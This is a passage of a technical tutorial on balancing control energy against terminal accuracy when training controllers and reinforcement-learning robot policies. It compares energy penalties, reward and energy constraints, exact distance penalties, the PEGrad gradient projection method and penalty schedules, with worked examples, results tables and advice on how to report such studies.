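In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) applied a constraint of this kind to reinforcement learning. They trained policies to minimize a quantity such as power while keeping the task reward above a lower limit.

In simulated benchmark tasks with a maximum reward of 1 per step, the lower limit on reward was 0.9 and the quantity to be minimised was the size of the control signal. On the cart-pole, the signal's size averaged 0.30 under the constrained policy, compared with 0.73 under the benchmark's built-in control penalty and 1.92 with no penalty. All three policies earned a reward of about 0.89 over the whole episode. For a standing humanoid, the constraint reduced the signal's size by 80 per cent compared with the built-in penalty, at almost the same reward. A walking humanoid saved energy by slowing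 down, and its reward in the second half of the episode fell from 0.99 to the limit of 0.90.

Bohez and colleagues also simulated Minitaur, a four-legged robot, on rough ground. Training minimised the sum of motor power and a penalty for collisions between the legs and the body, subject to a minimum-speed constraint. For comparison, they trained policies with fixed weights on that sum and on a speed reward that stopped increasing at the target speed. The table shows the results for a target of 0.5 m/s, averaged over four training runs.

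| Training method | Average speed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight 0.003 | 0.00 m/s | 61 W |
| Fixed weight 0.001 | 0.63 m/s | 251 W |
| Fixed weight 0.0003 | 0.63 m/s | 333 W |
| Fixed weight 0.0001 | 0.76 m/s | 808 W |
| Minimum-speed constraint | 0.55 m/s | 143 W |

The highest weight produced an idle policy at every target speed from 0.1 to 0.5 m/s, and the lower weights mostly made the robot move faster than necessary. The constrained policies stayed within 0.05 m/s of the target. They also used the least power of the policies that reached the target, except at 0.1 m/s, where the policy trained with a fixed weight of 0.0003 used 112 W and the constrained policy used 127 W.

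With a single Lagrange multiplier, the robot swung between walking too slowly and too fast during training. Bohez and colleagues got steadier results by using a neural network to set a separate multiplier for each state. This also makes the constraint stricter, because a limit on average reward allows failures if better performance at other times makes up for them. In the running example, a required success rate of 95 per cent would let a policy stand still in one trial in twenty and save 5 per cent of the energy.

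In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the limit on energy instead. They trained BRUCE, a humanoid robot 70 centimetres tall, to maximize its walking reward while using at most 60 joules in 24 seconds at 0.1 m/s. Nine fixed weights on an energy penalty, between 0.001 and 0.1, had all failed because low weights saved little energy and high ones made the robot fall. With the limit, the robot used 2.3 times less energy than with the penalty and about 6 times less than with a conventional planning controller.

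An energy limit does not protect accuracy, though, because a controller must miss the target if the limit is below the minimum energy for exact arrival. Huang and colleagues had to search for a limit that the robot could meet while still walking well, which took around four hours of training. This search is easier to interpret than one for μ because the limit is in joules. They used only two constraints, on energy and gait symmetry, because training became less stable as they added more. The update printed in the paper for the weight on energy has the wrong sign, and would lower that weight when the robot uses too much energy.

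### Using the distance instead of its square

An energy penalty causes a miss because the slope of a squared error vanishes at the target. The plain distance |x(T) − x\*| has the same slope all the way to the target, so we can use it as the loss and minimize

|x(T) − x\*| + μE

In the running example, a constant push that stops a distance r short gives r + μ(1 − r)²/2. The derivative with respect to r is

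1 − μ(1 − r)

If μ is at most 1, this is never negative for r between 0 and 1, so stopping further from the target never helps. Overshooting increases both the distance and the energy. The best error is therefore exactly zero for μ up to 1, and 1 − 1/μ for larger μ.

| Penalty weight μ | Error with the squared loss | Error with the plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
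| 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 10 | 91% | 90% |

Minimizing the distance plus μE is equivalent to giving error a fixed weight of 1/μ relative to energy. When this weight is 1 or more, the controller reaches the target.

The largest weight μ that still gives exact arrival depends on the task. For a linear system with Gramian W and gap v, it is 1 divided by the length of W⁻¹v. This is 0.073 for the two-state task from (1, 0.5) to (0, 0) and 0.031 for the task from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, −1). In the chain whose nodes pass on half their value, bringing the tenth node to 1 and the others to 0 requires a μ below about 0.000004. The value of μ does not matter once it is below the threshold, whereas with a squared loss every positive μ leaves some error.

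Mathematicians call a penalty of this kind exact. *Exact penalization of terminal constraints for optimal control problems* (Gugat and Zuazua, 2016) shows that such a penalty recovers the minimum-energy control for linear systems that can reach every state. *Exact Penalty Functions for Optimal Control Problems II* (Dolgopolik, 2019) extends the result to other objectives and to limits on the control signal, provided the target lies inside the set of reachable states. In one of its examples, the target lies on the edge of that set, and stopping a distance d away lowers the objective, before the penalty is added, by √d. For small d, this reduction is larger than any fixed multiple of d, so no weight on the distance is large enough to make the penalty exact.

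For nonlinear systems in general, Dolgopolik proves only that the best route remains a local optimum of the penalized problem if the system's linear approximation along that route is controllable. Training may still stop at another local optimum that misses the target.

The disadvantage of the plain distance is its kink at the target, where the slope jumps from −1 to 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and μ = 0.1, a constant push approaches −1 in steps of about 0.1 and then oscillates across it, with errors of up to 0.11. Gradually lowering the learning rate makes the oscillations die out.

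Rounding off the kink also stops the jumps, but it brings back some error. If we replace the distance |m| with √(m² + 0.01²), the best controller at μ = 0.1 misses by 0.001, compared with 0.09 for a squared loss. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) explains that a kink is generally necessary for zero error, because every smooth penalty is flat at the target.

### Lowering energy without changing the task result

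The designer can also rank the two goals, so that training lowers energy only in directions that do not affect the task. For this, training computes one gradient for the task, g_R, and another for energy, g_E. It then removes the part of g_E that lies along g_R:

g_E − (g_R · g_E / g_R · g_R) g_R

What remains is at right angles to the task gradient, so a small step along it leaves the task result unchanged to first order.

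In the running example, gradient descent from (4, 1) takes the controller u = wt + b to (2.4, −2.2), where its energy is 0.74. The final state stays the same if b changes by half as much as w in the opposite direction. A projected energy step changes them in this way and shrinks w by a fraction η/15, where η is the learning rate. Repeated steps move the controller along the line of fixed points to (0, −1), and its energy falls to 0.5 while the error stays at zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, w halves about every 104 rounds, which is 100 times as fast as the drift under an energy penalty with μ = 0.01.

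The task gradient is zero on the line itself, so it no longer defines a direction to avoid. If the system is known, we can use the gradient of the final state instead.

*Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (Peri, Perincherry and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version for reinforcement learning called PEGrad. It estimates task reward and energy with separate networks and projects the energy gradient at every training step. If the projected gradient is longer than the task gradient, PEGrad shortens it to the same length, so the designer does not have to set a weight.

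PEGrad was tested on ten simulated tasks with four-legged and humanoid robots, with three training runs per task. Energy was measured as the sum of the absolute motor torques, a stand-in for battery current. On average, PEGrad used 64 per cent less energy than ordinary training at comparable task performance. The baseline for the six four-legged tasks had no energy penalty, so a penalty with a well-chosen fixed weight would also give part of this saving. In four of those six tasks, PEGrad achieved a better trade-off between energy and performance than the four fixed weights tested. The best fixed weight varied between tasks. For example, a weight of 0.1 worked when the simulated dog had to walk, but made it crawl when it had to run.

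Peri and colleagues compared PEGrad with a method that projects the energy gradient only when it conflicts with the task gradient and does not limit its length. On the four humanoid tasks, this method reduced energy so much that the robots hardly moved, fell over and earned almost no reward. They suspect the missing length limit caused this. Their explanation would fit how idle policies arise, because a policy that has not yet learned the task may have a weak task gradient and a strong energy gradient.

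They also trained a controller for a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. The table gives the average torque over time.

| Controller | Torque when standing | Torque when walking |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's controller | 3.97 Nm | 4.58 Nm |
| Fixed torque penalty, tuned by hand | 2.52 Nm | 4.68 Nm |
| PEGrad | 2.45 Nm | 3.94 Nm |

When walking, the robot drew 20 per cent less current with the PEGrad controller than with the tuned-penalty controller, and 13 per cent less than with the manufacturer's. When standing, it drew slightly more with PEGrad than with the tuned penalty. With a controller trained without any penalty, it made large jumps and did not complete the walk. In further tests on concrete and grass, with two trials each, the robot again drew the least current with PEGrad. It sometimes walked more slowly than commanded on these surfaces, so energy per metre would be a fairer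 measure.

The length limit can also stop the energy reduction too early. If we apply PEGrad with small steps to the two-parameter controller, starting from (4, 1), the task gradient shrinks to zero as the state reaches the target, and the permitted energy step shrinks with it. Training ends at an energy of about 0.64, compared with 0.74 without PEGrad and a minimum of 0.5. This may matter less in reinforcement learning, where the estimated task gradient is noisy and rarely vanishes.

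Adam also weakens the guarantee. It would tend to change w and b by equal amounts, so the energy step would move the final state, though the next task gradient can correct the resulting error.

PEGrad also preserves only the aspects of performance that the task reward measures. In early tests on the Go2, one policy saved torque by making the robot raise its body and take short, rapid steps, and another made it walk on two legs and drag the other two. The team added a reward for resembling recorded movements to get a natural gait.

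### Changing the penalty weight during training

We can use an energy penalty to shape the control signal early in training, then remove it. Suppose we train the two-parameter controller from (4, 1) with a learning rate of 0.1, using μ = 1 for 500 rounds and μ = 0 for another 100. The penalty first flattens the signal, but the state stops about halfway to the target. Training without the penalty then brings the state the rest of the way, with a final error below 0.000001 and an energy of 0.5005. Training with a constant μ of 0.01 is far slower and never reaches the target exactly.

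If the penalty ends after only 50 rounds, the signal is still far from flat at that point, and the final energy is 0.61. The last phase must also be long enough for the controller to reach the target in the hard directions.

In reinforcement learning, a policy may learn to stay idle if the penalty is large at the start of training. Starting with a small penalty and raising it slowly is safer, as with the Solo12 robot, but the final penalty weight still causes error.

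### What a sweep over penalty weights can miss

If the required accuracy is unclear, designers can train controllers with many different relative weights on error and energy, plot each controller's error against its energy, and choose one from the resulting frontier. For a linear system, this sweep can find every point on the frontier if training converges.

In a nonlinear system, a sweep over μ may miss part of the frontier. On a plot of terminal loss L against energy E, points with the same L + μE lie on a straight line, and μ sets its slope. Minimizing L + μE moves this line towards the origin until it just touches the frontier. Where the frontier bulges away from the origin, the line always touches a point to one side of the bulge first, so the sweep misses the points on the bulge.

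The system dx/dt = x − x³ + u has such a bulge when it must cross the ridge between −1 and 1. If the controller has plenty of time to move the state, a perfect sweep finds only controllers that leave it between −1 and −0.84 or very close to 1. If the designer can accept an error of 1.5, the state only has to reach −0.5, which takes an energy of 0.28. However, the lowest-energy acceptable controller in the sweep crosses the ridge and uses about 0.5.

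A constraint correctly specifies the lower-energy solution, but simple updates to the constraint's weight do not find it either. At any fixed weight, the controller can improve its objective by moving away from −0.5 in one direction or the other. Ramirez and colleagues show the same problem in a small example, minimizing cos x while keeping sin x below a limit. No fixed weight gives the right answer, and the simple update oscillates or gets stuck at an end of the range. With a strong damping term, which has the same effect as an augmented Lagrangian, training found the correct solution for every limit they tested.

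Ramirez and colleagues also object to fixed penalties because they are hard to tune. When they trained an image classifier that had to remove about half its connections, they needed seven training runs to find a suitable penalty weight. In another test, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70 per cent to one class. None of 20 fixed weights came within a percentage point of 70 per cent. When the weight was instead adjusted during training, 15 of 20 step sizes did. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight, so the test shows only that the step size is easier to choose.

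Their third objection is about accountability. If a designer relaxes an error limit from 0.01 to 0.05, the change is visible in the specification. Raising μ can have the same effect on the controller but look like routine tuning.

The paper also presents the case for penalties, which are simple, often work well enough, and suit preferences that have no natural threshold. Constrained training can oscillate, and a controller that meets a limit in training may exceed it in new conditions. Ramirez and colleagues accept these points but reply that penalties do not prevent failures in new conditions either. They recommend constraints for firm requirements and penalties for preferences. In a steering task with a known tolerance, that means limiting the error and minimising energy within that limit. Without a known tolerance, a sweep is more useful because it shows how much energy each gain in accuracy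 takes.

### Reporting error and energy

Whichever objective a study uses, it should report terminal error and energy separately, because low energy can mask a large terminal error in a single value of L + μE. The study should also state whether its definition of energy includes the factor of one half and, if it uses reinforcement learning, report the success rate.

If the minimum energy is known, the report should compare the controller's energy with the minimum for the error it achieved. In the running example, a controller with an error of 0.05 and an energy of 0.47 uses 4 per cent more energy than necessary, because a constant push with the same error needs only 0.451. Compared with exact arrival, the same controller would seem to save 6 per cent.

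A report should also give the starting parameters, the optimizer, the learning rate and any changes to it, the number of training rounds, and the stopping rule, because these all affect how much energy the trained controller uses.

The report should also explain how the best model was chosen, since picking the best of many noisy results makes a method look better than it usually is. In one comparison, Peri and colleagues plot both the highest-scoring checkpoint and the average over all runs, so readers can see the difference. For the running example, a complete report could state that five runs started from random weights between −0.1 and 0.1, that each trained for 1,000 rounds with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, and that the last round of each run was kept. It would also give the mean and the largest terminal error next to the mean energy and the minimum of 0.5.
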